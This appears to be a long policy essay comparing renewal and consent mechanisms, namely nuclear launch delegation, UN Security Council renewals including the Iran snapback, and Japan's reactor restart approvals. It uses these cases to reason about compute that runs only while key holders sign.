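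Someone also had to be able to order an attack if the president could not. In 1958 Time reported that "a complex of top officials in Washington" could do so if he was out of action. Eisenhower had already gone further in 1957, when he approved a policy that allowed certain military commanders to use nuclear weapons without a new order if an attack left no time or means to reach him. Detailed instructions followed by the end of 1959. The government kept this advance delegation secret for decades.

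Soviet leaders suspected something of the kind. In December 1957 the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, claimed in a letter to the British prime minister that the American secretary of state had openly said an officer on the spot could decide whether to begin military action. The Foreign Broadcast Information Service quoted the letter and treated it as part of the same campaign about accidental war.

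Advance delegation removes the advantage of killing the president, but a commander then has to work out why the president is silent. A telephone line can go dead because of an enemy missile or a faulty cable. If the commander wrongly concludes that Washington has been destroyed, the delegated authority takes effect when it shouldn't. Delegation also gives the power to start a nuclear war to more people, each of whom might misjudge a crisis.

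In Britain, the prime minister makes the decision in advance. Each new prime minister writes identical letters to the commanders of the country's four missile submarines. Each letter stays in a safe on board, and the commander opens it only after concluding that an attack has destroyed the British government. Accounts of these "letters of last resort" mention four possible instructions: retaliate, do not retaliate, use your own judgement, or place the submarine under an ally's command. Officials destroy the letters unopened when the prime minister leaves office.

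An enemy planning to destroy London can't know what the letters say, so the letters make an attack on the prime minister less attractive even if they tell the submarines to do nothing. But the threat is credible only if the crew can fire without help from ashore. British submarines carry no PALs, so the crew could launch without a code, although several crew members would have to cooperate.

The commander must also avoid mistaking a radio failure for the end of the government. In a 2019 report for the Institute for Security and Technology, Rear Admiral John Gower describes a British system that uses several transmission paths, different frequencies and fall-back equipment so that the prime minister can send an order at any time. The more reliable these links are, the less likely it is that a long silence is due to a radio failure.

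The political scientist Vipin Narang argued in another 2019 report for the Institute that all states hand over the ability to use nuclear weapons at some point, whoever formally has the authority, but at different times. On this view, a PAL delays the handover until the code arrives, while Britain completes it before the submarine leaves port.

### How automatic was Perimeter?

The Soviet Perimeter system is the best-known exception to the rule that nuclear weapons stay idle when no message arrives. The War Zone compares two accounts of it. In one, a 1993 New York Times story, military officials would send a coded message to switch the system on during a crisis. If sensors then detected a nuclear attack on Moscow and communications with the top commanders had broken down, Perimeter would, without human approval, signal special rockets to transmit launch orders to the rest of the Soviet arsenal.

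The journalist David Hoffman gave a different account in a 2009 book and in interviews about it. A Soviet leader who didn't know whether missiles were coming could activate the system. If a strike then wiped out the leadership, three duty officers in a deep underground bunker would have to decide whether to launch the command rockets.

In both accounts, somebody has to switch the system on beforehand, so a broken telephone line on a quiet day would not have led to a launch. Once the system is on, silence combined with signs of an attack is enough to fire the missiles in the 1993 account, but in Hoffman's it transfers the choice to three people who may decide against launching. That would make Perimeter closer to Eisenhower's delegation. Hoffman's version is more specific and fits other reports that the system was only "semi-automatic". There is too little public information to rule out the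 1993 account, or to establish that the system always worked in the same way.

Hoffman's account also suggests why Perimeter might have made a mistaken war less likely. A leader who fears that the country can't retaliate if orders stop arriving has to decide within minutes whether to trust the radar. With Perimeter active, the leader could wait to see whether any missiles landed. The drawback was that a few officers, cut off from everyone above them, might make the final decision.

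In 2019 two retired US officers, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, proposed a similar system for the United States. Other experts immediately criticized the idea, and The War Zone found no evidence that the US military was planning to build it.

### The reward for silencing a holder

These arrangements all respond to the same danger. If nuclear weapons work only on one person's order, an enemy can disarm the country by killing that person before the order is given, without destroying any missiles. Each additional person who can give the order makes such an attack less likely to succeed. Suppose an enemy has a 90 percent chance of silencing each person, and the outcomes are independent. The chance of silencing all of them falls to 59 percent if there are five people and 35 percent if there are ten.

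But each of those people could also give the order wrongly. If each has a one in 1,000 chance of doing so in a given year, the chance that at least one of ten does is about one in 100. All these figures are invented for illustration. Governments have accepted some of this extra risk because they feared an attack on their leaders more.

Even in a conventional conflict between the United States and China or Russia, each side might attack the other's command and communications to gain an advantage in the fighting, according to another report from the Institute for Security and Technology. The side under attack could then have trouble telling whether its enemy also meant to cut off its nuclear forces.

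The same reasoning applies to computing that runs only while holders sign, except that the attacker wants a halt. The attacker could be a company or state whose own chips are outside the scheme and which would gain an advantage while everyone else's chips were stopped. If all three holders must sign, the attacker needs to disable only one and can choose the one with the weakest protection. Suppose three independent attacks each have a 20 percent chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds and stops the system is about 49 percent. If only two of the three holders must sign, the attacker needs two successes, and the chance falls to about 10 percent.

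Such an attack would achieve less than destroying a nuclear command, since the chips could start again once the missing holder recovered. It would also be far less dangerous for the attacker, because a cyberattack on a signing office may be hard to trace and easy to deny, while killing a president means war. Attackers might therefore be more willing to try it, and to try more than once.

Naming a successor works less well for chips that need a signature to keep running. A president who decides not to launch also sends no order, but commanders can look for other evidence, such as explosions, before they conclude that the president is dead. A chip responds the same way whether the holder of the signing key refuses to sign or is unable to. If a deputy could sign whenever a signature was late, the deputy could overrule a holder who had withheld it because of a real danger.

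Designers could avoid this by asking holders who object to publish a signed refusal, and letting the deputy act only if nothing arrives. But a different attacker, who wants the chips to keep running, could then cut off the communications of a holder who was about to refuse and wait for the deputy to sign. Whether a scheme should have deputies depends on which attack its designers consider more likely, and on whether the deputies would judge the danger independently.

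Operators would lose money in every unwanted stop, so they have reason to prepare a way to run when the holders' signatures are missing. They might buy chips that the scheme doesn't cover, obtain signatures in advance or press for an emergency exemption. A government that relied on the chips for its defence would have an even stronger case for an exemption, much like the military's case for advance delegation. It might keep the exemption secret, as Eisenhower's administration did with the delegation.

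The holders could look for such workarounds by letting the permission lapse briefly and checking whether any chips kept running. But each test would interrupt ordinary work, and an operator who expected the test could shut down as required and save the workaround for a real pause.

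## Security Council renewals and the Iran sanctions snapback

The United Nations Security Council has long used permission to continue. It approves peacekeeping forces, aid routes and teams of sanctions monitors for a few months or a year at a time, and each must stop unless the Council votes to renew it.

A resolution passes if at least nine of the fifteen members vote for it and none of the five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) votes against it. So any seven members can block a resolution by withholding their votes, and a permanent member can block one alone by voting against it.

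A permanent member that abstains or stays away doesn't block a Security Council resolution. In 1997 China objected to keeping UN troops in Haiti, which recognised Taiwan, the self-governing island that China claims. According to the Los Angeles Times' *China Vows Veto of Macedonia Force Renewal*, the Chinese ambassador then said he had no new instructions and left the chamber, and the other fourteen members authorised the troops. China could let the mission continue without approving it, but a key holder can't do this under a lock that needs every holder's signature, because a missing signature counts as a refusal.

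### The reverse veto

Besides blocking new measures, a permanent member of the UN Security Council can use its veto to keep an open-ended measure in force. The legal scholar David Caron called this second power the "reverse veto" in a 1993 article in the *American Journal of International Law*. The pressing case at the time was Iraq, which had been under UN sanctions since it invaded Kuwait in 1990. The sanctions had no end date, so lifting them would take a new resolution, which the United States or Britain could veto even if every other member supported it.

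An end date removes the reverse veto, which is a permanent member's power to keep a measure in force indefinitely by blocking any resolution to end it. If the Council approves a measure for six months, its supporters need a new resolution to extend it, and any permanent member can end the measure by vetoing that resolution.

| | Measure without an end date | Measure with an end date |
|---|---|---|
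| If members cannot agree | It continues | It stops |
| What one permanent member can do alone | Keep it going | End it |
| Example | UN sanctions on Iraq after 1990 | The UN force in Macedonia |

A measure with an end date needs the same votes to start as an indefinite one. The end date determines who will have the stronger position later, when circumstances and alliances may have changed. It can also make a measure easier to start, because a doubtful member risks less by agreeing to six months than by agreeing indefinitely.

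### China and the force in Macedonia

In early 1999, 1,050 UN soldiers were watching Macedonia's borders with Albania and Yugoslavia from 16 observation posts and patrol bases to keep the Balkan wars from spreading into the country. The force cost about $4 million a month, and its mandate was due to run out on 28 February. With violence growing in neighbouring Kosovo, the UN Secretary-General recommended extending the mandate by six months.

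A few weeks before the vote, Macedonia established diplomatic relations with Taiwan. China had warned that it might veto the extension if Macedonia did so, according to The Washington Times (2001). On 25 February, China vetoed the extension, with 13 members voting in favour and Russia abstaining (United Nations, 1999).

China's ambassador, Qin Huasun, told the Council that the force had met its original goals and that the UN should spend its limited money where the need was greater, for instance in Africa. According to Inter Press Service, he called the suggestion that Taiwan played a role "totally groundless". Macedonia's representative blamed "bilateral considerations", and *China Vetoes*, an Associated Press report (Winfield, 1999), described the vote as China striking back. The earlier warning makes Qin's denial hard to believe. The Secretary-General had praised the force's success, but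 he had also written that peace in Macedonia still depended largely on events in Kosovo.

The thirteen governments that wanted the force to stay could not extend its mandate, which ended three days later. NATO began bombing Yugoslavia in March. In 2001 ethnic Albanian rebels fought government troops in Macedonia. It is uncertain whether the UN force would have prevented the fighting there, because its soldiers could monitor and report but had no authority to stop and search people crossing the border.

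China did not get Macedonia to change its mind quickly, and Macedonia kept its ties with Taiwan until 2001. A similar refusal had worked better two years earlier, when China blocked a plan to send military observers to Guatemala, which also recognised Taiwan. The Los Angeles Times reports that China changed its position ten days later, presumably after Guatemala promised to stop supporting Taiwan's campaign for UN membership. Guatemala could make that promise without breaking off relations with Taiwan, so China was asking for much less than it wanted from Macedonia.

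The observers for Guatemala had not yet been deployed, so China was withholding permission to start. Its refusal was still harmful, because Guatemala's peace accords needed monitoring at once.

### Nine years of aid to Syria

In July 2014 the Council allowed UN convoys to carry aid into opposition-held parts of Syria without the Syrian government's consent. The convoys could use four crossings from Turkey, Iraq and Jordan. China and Syria's ally Russia argued that such deliveries undermined Syrian sovereignty and that aid should go through government territory as soon as possible. The Council renewed the authority ten times, on increasingly narrow terms.

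| Decision | Crossings | Length of authority |
|---|---|---|
| July 2014 | 4 | 6 months |
| December 2014 to December 2018 (five renewals) | 4 | 12 months each time |
| January 2020 | 2 | 6 months |
| July 2020 | 1 | 12 months |
| July 2021 | 1 | 12 months, in two halves |
| July 2022 | 1 | 6 months |
| January 2023 | 1 | 6 months |
| July 2023 | None | No agreement |

From 2019, most renewals came only after vetoes, rival drafts and failed votes. Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council's work, traces this history in *In Hindsight* (2023). A Russian veto had become an ordinary step in the negotiation, after which both sides wrote new drafts. On 8 July 2022, for example, Russia vetoed a twelve-month renewal. Four days later the Council approved a six-month renewal by 12 votes to none, with the United States, Britain and France abstaining, according to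 an Associated Press report quoted by CounterVortex.

Russia obtained these concessions without having to end the operation. Each time, the other members had to choose between a smaller operation and none, and the smaller one then became the starting point for the next round. By 2020 the operation had lost three of its four crossings, and no later renewal restored any of them.

In 2023 the authority was due to expire on 10 July. Switzerland and Brazil, which drafted the resolution, asked for a twelve-month renewal, while Russia wanted six months. The Council's three African members and the United Arab Emirates proposed nine as a compromise, and all ten elected members supported it. Late in the talks, the United Arab Emirates passed on a suggestion from Russia and Syria for six months, plus three more if the Syrian government agreed in writing. The drafters left this out of the draft because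 they thought most members would reject it.

On 11 July thirteen members voted for a nine-month renewal, China abstained and Russia vetoed it. Russia's own six-month draft won only two votes. Its ambassador, Vasily Nebenzya, had said beforehand that if Russia's draft failed, the mechanism "can as well shut down". This time he did not return to the negotiations.

The three months in dispute mattered because they would have moved the next deadline to a different season. The nine-month draft, which the United Nations (2023) published, ran until 10 April 2024. Russia's ran until 10 January, which PBS's *UN ends aid to northwest Syria from Turkey* describes as mid-winter. A threat to stop aid is more frightening when people living in tents need heating and blankets, so a January deadline would have given Russia more leverage in the next round of negotiations.

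The last crossing on the list, Bab al-Hawa, had carried about 85 percent of the UN aid that reached north-west Syria by truck from Turkey. On the final day of the Council's authorization, 79 trucks used it and 20 used Bab al-Salam (Security Council Report, 2023). Syria itself had opened Bab al-Salam and one other crossing after an earthquake in February, and both were still available when the authorization lapsed.

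Two days after the veto, the Syrian government offered to let the UN use Bab al-Hawa for six months. It required the UN not to communicate with groups that it called terrorist, and to let the Red Cross and the Syrian Red Crescent supervise aid distribution. The UN's humanitarian office accepted that Syria's permission could be a lawful basis for the convoys but objected to these conditions, partly because neither organisation was present in the area. UN trucks did not use the crossing again until September.

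The lapse therefore moved the power to grant permission from the Council to the Syrian government, whose consent the Council had set out to bypass in 2014. It also ended the mandate of the UN team that checked the trucks at Bab al-Hawa. Russia and China, which preferred a halt to the terms on offer, welcomed Syria's decision and began to treat the matter as one between Syria and the UN.

### How the Iran snapback reversed the veto

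In 2015 Iran agreed with six powers to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The United States and its European allies wanted a way to restore the UN sanctions if Iran broke the agreement. Restoring them would normally take a new resolution, which Russia or China could veto.

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)* solved this by changing the question that members would vote on:

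1. Any state taking part in the deal could notify the Council of what it believed was a significant failure to keep the commitments.
2. The Council then had 30 days to vote on a draft that would keep the sanctions lifted. If no member submitted such a draft within ten days, the Council's president had to.
3. If the Council did not adopt the draft, the old sanctions applied again from midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day.

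A veto can only defeat a resolution. The resolution in step 2 would have kept the sanctions off, so the United States, Britain or France could bring them back alone by vetoing it. A Russian or Chinese veto would have had the same effect. Diplomats called the procedure "snapback".

Under this scheme, sanctions relief continued by default until a state sent a notification. The relief would then lapse after 30 days unless the Council voted to continue it. France, for example, could both send the notification and veto the draft resolution, so it could effectively end the relief alone. The delay left time for a settlement, and the complaining state could cancel the process by telling the Council that the problem was resolved.

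Russia and China voted for the resolution, which the Council adopted unanimously (United Nations, *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement*, 2015). In exchange for giving up their veto over the return of sanctions, they got a time limit on the snapback. It would expire on 18 October 2025, and the Council would then stop considering the Iranian nuclear issue, unless a state had restored the sanctions before that date.

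#### The American attempt of 2020

The United States left the deal in May 2018 but tried to use the snapback in August 2020. In a legal argument that the United Nations (2020) circulated, American officials noted that the resolution named the United States as a participant. They said the deal was a non-binding political arrangement, so leaving it could not take away a right that the resolution gave the United States.

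The remaining participants and the Council's president replied that a state that had left the deal could not start the process. After the 30 days, the United States declared the sanctions restored. The same day, Secretary-General António Guterres wrote that he could not proceed because of the uncertainty. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program and UN Sanctions Reimposition* (2026) describes the effort as a failure. The Biden administration reversed the American position in February 2021.

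The drafters made sanctions return automatically once a state entitled to complain had done so, but they did not say who would settle a dispute about whether a state was still entitled. The Council's president, the Secretary-General and most Council members treated the notification as invalid, so it had no effect.

#### The European trigger of 2025

Britain, France and Germany, which were still in the deal, sent their own notification on 28 August 2025. They said Iran had far exceeded the agreed nuclear limits and restricted inspections. Because of the 30-day wait, they would have lost the power to restore sanctions if they had notified the Council much later than mid-September.

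The expiry date put pressure on both sides. Britain said it had offered to extend Resolution 2231 if Iran cooperated with inspectors again, dealt with concerns about its uranium stockpile and returned to serious talks. Iran did not accept, and maintained that the resolution's dates were binding and that the three governments had no right to restore sanctions.

On 19 September, South Korea, as president of the Council, put the required draft to a vote. Mishra (2025) reported for UN News that only Russia, China, Algeria and Pakistan voted for it. Nine members voted against it and two abstained. The draft was five votes short of passing, so the Western powers did not need their vetoes.

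Russia and China then proposed to extend the resolution for six months, until 18 April 2026, without the British conditions, according to Security Council Report's *Vote on a Draft Resolution to Delay the “Snapback” of UN Sanctions* (2025). The Council rejected the proposal on 26 September by the same 4 to 9 vote, according to Iran International's *UN rejects Russian-Chinese push to delay Iran sanctions snapback* (2025), and the sanctions returned the next day.

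Russia, China and Iran refused to recognise the result. In a joint letter of 18 October, they argued that the three European governments had lost the right to complain because they had "ceased to perform" their own commitments. This argument is weaker than the similar one made against the United States in 2020, because the Europeans had never formally left the deal. They also objected that the Europeans had skipped steps in the deal's dispute procedure. The United Nations (2025) had circulated a letter making the same point before anyone triggered the snapback. Resolution 2231 "encourages" participants to use that procedure, but its paragraph on notifications does not make doing so a condition, so the text supports the Europeans on this point too.

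The argument has still had practical effects. The United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions* records that, at a meeting in March 2026, Russia and China objected to the Council discussing the sanctions at all. The committee that should oversee the sanctions has no chair and cannot work.

On 17 September 2026 Russia and China vetoed a one-year extension of the panel of experts that was supposed to report on violations of the Iran sanctions. The panel had never had any members because the two countries had rejected all eight candidates, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran sanctions* (2026). Britain's ambassador said the sanctions themselves remained "fully in force".

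The restored sanctions have no end date, so Russia and China cannot lift them without American, British and French consent. But the panel needed renewal every year, so Russia and China could end it by voting no. France has said it will study other ways to enforce the sanctions. The Siasat Daily's *Russia, China veto UN bid to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026) mentions one option, a monitoring team of willing governments like the one set up after Russia ended a similar panel on North Korea in 2024. Such a team would not need the Council's permission but would lack its authority.

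A chip that stops when no signature arrives would avoid one of these disputes, because anyone could see whether it had stopped. The 2020 dispute could still arise if a government left the agreement but kept its signing key, because the others would have to decide whether its refusal to sign still counted.

### What a renewal veto is worth

Suppose a running machine is worth $10 million a week to its operator and $2 million a week to each holder, and nobody gets anything while it is stopped. If one holder has a veto, that holder and the operator together stand to lose $12 million a week. Splitting this equally would give each $6 million. The holder already gets $2 million from the running machine, so the operator would pay the holder the remaining $4 million.

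If three holders each have a veto, the four parties together have 16 to lose, and an equal split gives each of them 4. The operator then pays 2 to each holder, or 6 in all. The operator pays more in total than it did with a sole holder, although each holder gets less. As the number of holders grows, the total payment approaches 8 and the operator is left with little more than 2.

A sole holder may also benefit from a halt, as a competitor of the operator would. Let *L* be what the operator loses in a week's halt and *g* what the holder gains. An agreement to keep running saves *L* − *g* between them. The holder needs *g* to be no worse off and also takes half of the saving, so the payment is:

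*g* + (*L* − *g*)/2 = (*L* + *g*)/2

In the first example, the holder loses 2 from a halt, so *g* is −2 and the payment is (10 − 2)/2 = 4. A holder who would gain 3 from a halt gets (10 + 3)/2 = 6.5. If the holder would gain more than 10, the operator would have to pay more than the machine is worth, so the halt goes ahead.

If the machine were instead an idle weapon with a one in 10,000 chance of being needed in any week, and the other figures stayed the same, the value of the sole holder's veto would fall from 4 a week to an average of 0.0004. If a crisis then raised the chance to one in two, the value would rise to 2.

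A weapon may be worth far more than 10 in the week it is needed. If the figures for that week were 10,000 times larger, the veto would be worth an average of 4 a week even in peacetime. But the owner of an idle weapon can break off talks on a quiet day and lose nothing, while the operator of a running machine loses 10 for every week without an agreement. The holder of the weapon's code therefore has little power to insist on payment before a crisis.

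The model assumes that everyone knows these values, that the operator can compensate the holder in a form the holder wants, and that the two sides split the savings equally. It also assumes that a halt takes full effect, that the operator has no substitute for the machine, and that nobody refuses now in order to influence a later negotiation. The Council's cases show where these assumptions fail, but they can't be used to test the figures, because nobody can value a border crossing and a diplomatic tie in the same unit.

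Guatemala fits the model reasonably well. It wanted the observers, had something China valued and gave it up within weeks. The thirteen governments that supported the force in Macedonia could not meet China's demand, because only Macedonia could make the concession China wanted. Macedonia may also have expected to manage without the UN soldiers, because some NATO troops were already in the country and diplomats had suggested that NATO could send peacekeepers if China did not relent. China also had a reason not to back down, because other governments thinking of recognising Taiwan were watching.

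The concessions over Syria between 2020 and January 2023 are close to what the model predicts for a holder who can tolerate the operation but can also threaten to end it. Security Council Report judged that keeping Bab al-Hawa open in those years suited both Russia and Syria. The breakdown in July 2023 fits a rise in *g*. Syria had shown after the earthquake that it could open crossings on its own authority, so a halt would no longer cut off all the aid and would put it under the control of Russia's ally.

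It is harder to explain why some members rejected Russia's six-month draft, since in a single round six months of aid would have been better for them than none. They may have expected Syria to let the trucks through anyway, or feared that another concession would invite further demands. In the model, two six-month renewals are equal to one twelve-month renewal if conditions stay the same. Russia's preference for short renewals makes sense if conditions change, because each new deadline lets Russia ask for more when a halt would do the most harm.

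With Iran, the three European governments were the holders, and the conditions they set for an extension correspond to the payment in the model. Iran rejected those conditions. One possible reason is that it expected Russia and China to ignore the sanctions, which would reduce the harm to Iran if they returned. In the model, if half of the operator's business survives a halt, its loss *L* drops from 10 to 5, and the payment to a sole holder who loses 2 from the halt drops from 4 to 1.5. Operators who expect to negotiate over every renewal would therefore gain from finding ways to run without permission, even if they never use them.

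## Japan's reactors and consent to restart

A nuclear power station, like an AI data centre, normally runs day and night for customers who depend on it, so stopping one costs money immediately. In March 2011 a tsunami led to meltdowns at the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) plant Fukushima Daiichi. At the time, Japan's 54 reactors supplied about 30 percent of its electricity. Fourteen months later none was running, although the government had never ordered the whole fleet to close.

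### How the fleet went offline

Japanese reactors had to stop for inspection about every 13 months. Before the accident, a reactor normally returned to service after its inspection. Afterwards, according to World Nuclear News' *First Japanese reactor resumes normal operation*, the government ordered 35 reactors that had stopped for inspection to stay offline and required permission to restart any that stopped later. The owner first had to complete a "stress test", a computer simulation of how the plant would cope with a disaster.

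Reactors that were still running could continue until their next inspection. In *Confirmation of the Safety of Nuclear Power Stations in Japan*, three ministers, Edano, Kaieda and Hosono (2011), stated that the running reactors complied with the law and that those stopped for inspection were also in a safe condition under it. Whether a reactor needed the extra permission therefore depended on when its 13-month operating period ended.

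By early 2012 only five reactors were running. World Nuclear News' *Japanese reactors await restart approvals* counted 32 that had stopped for inspection and had no permission to restart, and 17 that had stopped because of the tsunami or at the government's request. The last running reactor, Tomari 3 on the northern island of Hokkaido, stopped on 5 May 2012 for an inspection that was expected to take about 71 days, according to World Nuclear News' *Last Japanese reactor in outage*, but it is still off.

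The government had held many reactors back, but nobody had decided that Japan should be without nuclear power that May. Quintana (2012), in *What Price Nuclear Zero for Japan?*, blamed the situation on difficulty getting local approval for two reactors in Fukui prefecture and delays in setting up a new regulator.

Those two reactors, Ohi 3 and 4, restarted in July 2012, ending about two months without nuclear power. The government feared an electricity shortage that summer. The mayor of Osaka complained that the government had put together the safety guideline for restarts in just two days, according to Tech Wire Asia's *Japan Sets New Safety Standards for Nuclear Plants*. Both reactors stopped for inspection in September 2013, and Japan had no reactor running from the middle of that month until 11 August 2015, when Sendai 1 restarted on the southern island of Kyushu.

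The second halt at Ohi shows that a regulator can set a stricter condition for restarting a reactor than for keeping it running. In June 2013 the new regulator found no immediate safety problem at the two reactors and let them run until September, although any geological faults at the site were already there. Industrial Info Resources' *Zero nuclear power in Japan as mandatory inspection shutdowns kick in* reported that, once the reactors had stopped, the regulator would not review them for a restart until it had finished investigating the faults.

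| Reactor | Stopped | Reason for stopping | Restarted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mihama 3 | 2011 | Routine inspection | June 2021 |
| Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 | March 2012 | Scheduled inspection | January 2026 |
| Tomari 3 | May 2012 | Inspection of about 71 days | Expected in 2027 |
| Ohi 3 and 4 | September 2013 | Inspection due every 13 months | March and May 2018 |

### New rules and an unwritten veto

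Japan's new regulator, the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), began work in September 2012 and introduced stricter safety rules in July 2013. An NRA outline describes a "back-fitting" system that let the regulator enforce new requirements on already licensed plants. Four companies prepared to apply immediately for reviews of ten reactors. The Daily Herald's *Japan set to restart reactors after nuclear crisis* (2013) reported that each review would take several months and that reactors might reopen early in 2014. The first restart under the new rules came more than a year after that.

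Besides passing the review, companies sought the consent of the town and prefecture that hosted the plant. No statute requires this, as the Japan Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry body, has pointed out. But in 2011 the industry minister told Hokkaido's governor that her consent to Tomari 3's return to normal service was vital and that he would wait for it. Governors have a veto in practice as long as ministers and companies keep waiting for their consent.

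Because no law defined this veto, people could dispute who held it and what they could ask for. When the governor of Saga prefecture agreed to restart the Genkai plant, he complained that the status of his agreement was unclear. The government had widened the emergency planning zone around each plant from 10 to 30 kilometres, and many towns in the larger zone wanted a say too. Four of the eight mayors in Genkai's zone opposed a restart.

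Some governors also set conditions. In 2012 the governor of Ehime wanted four cabinet ministers to sign a document accepting responsibility before he would consent, because "we cannot trust verbal assurances" (Insurance Journal, 2012). In Fukui, a later governor listed three principles for deciding: safety, residents' understanding and improving local welfare (World Nuclear News, *Fukui governor approves restart of three reactors*).

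Courts could block a restart even when the governor had agreed to it. The Japan Times' *Fukui governor OKs reactor restarts at Takahama plant* (2015) reports that the governor consented while a court injunction still barred the company from starting the reactors.

### Kashiwazaki-Kariwa and the fleet in 2026

Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, a TEPCO plant in Niigata prefecture with seven reactors, is the largest nuclear power station in the world. The 2011 tsunami did not damage it, but a series of obstacles kept its No. 6 reactor off for almost 14 years after an inspection in March 2012.

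The governor, Hirohiko Izumida, was an early obstacle. He bitterly criticised TEPCO for even suggesting that it would apply for a safety review, according to a news archive at the University of Chicago. Reactors 6 and 7 passed their review in 2017, but security failings came to light in 2021, and the NRA did not lift its ban on operating the plant until 2023, according to The Marietta Times' *Japan gets local consent, clearing a last major hurdle* (2025). On 1 January 2024, an earthquake in the nearby Noto region revived residents' fears about evacuation.

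The industry ministry asked Niigata for consent in March 2024, and Governor Hideyo Hanazumi gave it in November 2025. The Japan Atomic Industrial Forum quotes him as saying that risks could never be zero, but that "vague anxieties" were not enough to halt the restart. The prefectural assembly endorsed his decision on 22 December as part of a wider budget vote.

TEPCO restarted the No. 6 reactor on 21 January 2026. It soon halted the reactor because of an alarm, restarted it on 9 February, and began commercial operation on 16 April, nearly two months late, according to Kyodo News' *Commercial operation begins at TEPCO's recently rebooted nuclear plant in Japan*. The reactor is due to stop for its next inspection in April 2027. It will also have to stop if TEPCO has not finished an antiterrorism facility by April 2031, according to Jiji Press' *TEPCO Delays Antiterror Facility Completion at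 Niigata N-Plant*.

Japan now has 33 usable reactors, and 15 of them have restarted since the accident. The World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Japan* lists ten more in the approval process. In January 2026 nuclear power supplied less than 10 percent of the country's electricity, and the government wanted to reach 20 percent by fiscal 2040, according to The Japan News' *Restarted Reactor Key Milestone in Japan Energy Policy* (2026).

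### What the shutdown cost

Power companies replaced most of the lost electricity by burning imported coal, gas and oil. *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) reports that the fossil-fuel share of generation rose from 62 to 88 percent in four years. The industry ministry estimated that replacing nuclear power cost an average of 3.1 trillion yen a year in 2011–2014, or 0.65 percent of GDP. Between January 2011 and December 2014, household electricity prices rose by 38 percent in the Tokyo region and 33 percent in Hokkaido.

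Neidell and colleagues estimated how many people died because dearer electricity led them to heat their homes less. They used monthly data from 2007 to 2014 for Japan's 21 largest cities, which have 28 percent of its population. Before the accident, prices moved almost together across the country. Afterwards they rose at different times and by different amounts, depending largely on how much nuclear power each region had used and which fuel replaced it. The researchers used these differences in three steps:

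1. They compared prices with household spending on electricity. A 10 percent price rise reduced consumption by about 3 percent two months later.
2. They compared deaths with temperature. Each extra hour below 0°C raised a city's monthly death rate by about 0.03 percent compared with an hour at 15–19°C.
3. They tested whether cold weather was deadlier when electricity cost more. A 10 percent price rise added about 0.01 percentage points to the effect of each freezing hour.

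The models controlled for each city's usual seasonal pattern and for changes that affected all the cities in the same month. The estimate was 320 extra deaths a year in the 21 cities, or 1,280 over four years. Applying the same effects to the whole country gave more than 4,500 extra deaths.

The researchers concluded that higher prices killed more people than the accident. They cite a projection of 130 deaths from radiation and an estimate of 1,232 from the evacuation. The total of 1,362 is slightly more than the deaths estimated in the 21 cities, so the conclusion depends on the national extrapolation. An earlier version made the comparison in its abstract, but the revised abstract omits it.

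The estimate also seems to count the effect of the whole price rise, although the shutdown did not cause all of it. Prices rose by 14 percent even in Okinawa, which had no nuclear power. The researchers acknowledge that world oil prices affected electricity bills.

Another weakness is that much of the sample's freezing weather occurred in one city. Sapporo, the only Hokkaido city in the sample, had about 2,000 freezing hours a year, while cities in the Tokyo region averaged 43. With about 1.9 million people, Sapporo would account for roughly 60 percent of the time people in the sample spent in freezing weather. Northern households use kerosene and gas heaters more than households elsewhere, so electricity prices should matter less there. The researchers repeated the analysis without the northern cities and still found that higher prices made freezing weather deadlier. That supports the link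 between prices and deaths, but not necessarily the size of the total.

The estimate could be too low because of other omissions, such as deaths from air pollution caused by the extra fossil fuel. The evidence that higher prices caused deaths is fairly good, but the figure of 4,500 is much less certain.

### The case for stopping

Whether the shutdown was worthwhile depends on how its death toll compares with the harm from accidents it might have prevented. Comparing its toll with Fukushima's does not settle this, because the shutdown could not undo that accident. Preventing one accident as deadly as Fukushima would not offset the shutdown's 4,500 deaths. But removing a 10 percent chance of a hypothetical accident that would kill 45,000 people would save 4,500 lives on average, equal to the shutdown's toll. Fukushima also forced a huge evacuation and left land unsafe to live on, and a count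 of deaths leaves out both.

In 2011, complying with the law was weak evidence that a plant was safe, since the Fukushima plant had held a licence. Under the new rules, TEPCO has spent nearly 1.2 trillion yen on safety work at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, including backup power and a reservoir for emergency cooling, according to CNA's *Japan restarts operations at world's largest nuclear plant*. Owners have a strong reason to finish such work when they earn nothing until it is done.

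The reviews also gave the regulator a chance to catch false information before a reactor restarted. In January 2026 it emerged that Chubu Electric Power had falsified earthquake-resistance data for its Hamaoka plant, and in September the company withdrew its application to restart two reactors there, according to *Japan's Nuclear Power Plants in 2026* (2026).

These gains don't show that every reactor had to stay off throughout its review. The regulator let Ohi run for months under the new rules. A shorter shutdown, with deadlines for the remaining work, might have achieved much of the improvement at lower cost, though owners would have had less reason to hurry.

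### Why a short halt can last for years

While a reactor is running, its opponents need an order from a court or the government to stop it. Once it has stopped, they only have to block one of the consents needed to restart it. A shutdown therefore shifts the advantage from the reactor's supporters to its opponents, even if the reactor is no more dangerous than before.

A local holder may also lose little by refusing. Kashiwazaki-Kariwa sends its electricity to the Tokyo area, and another company supplies Niigata's households, so the prefecture bore the risk of an accident without getting the power. A governor who consents may take the blame if something goes wrong, but few people would blame a governor who refuses for extra winter deaths in distant cities. TEPCO's investors did react, and its shares fell by as much as 6.7 percent in one day when the governor's decision was delayed, according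 to Energy Connects' *Japan's Biggest Nuclear Plant Must Wait Longer for Restart Nod*.

Local refusal explains only part of the lost time, however. Niigata took 20 months to answer the ministry's request, but the shutdown lasted almost 14 years. Tomari 3 in Hokkaido has been off even longer, although Hokkaido had more to gain from a restart, since its power company plans to cut household bills by 11 percent when the reactor returns. Safety reviews and the companies' own failings also caused long delays, and each delay allowed time for new objections.

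Long halts also make restarting harder. Kashiwazaki-Kariwa's superintendent told CNA that half the people working at the No. 6 reactor had never worked at an operating plant.

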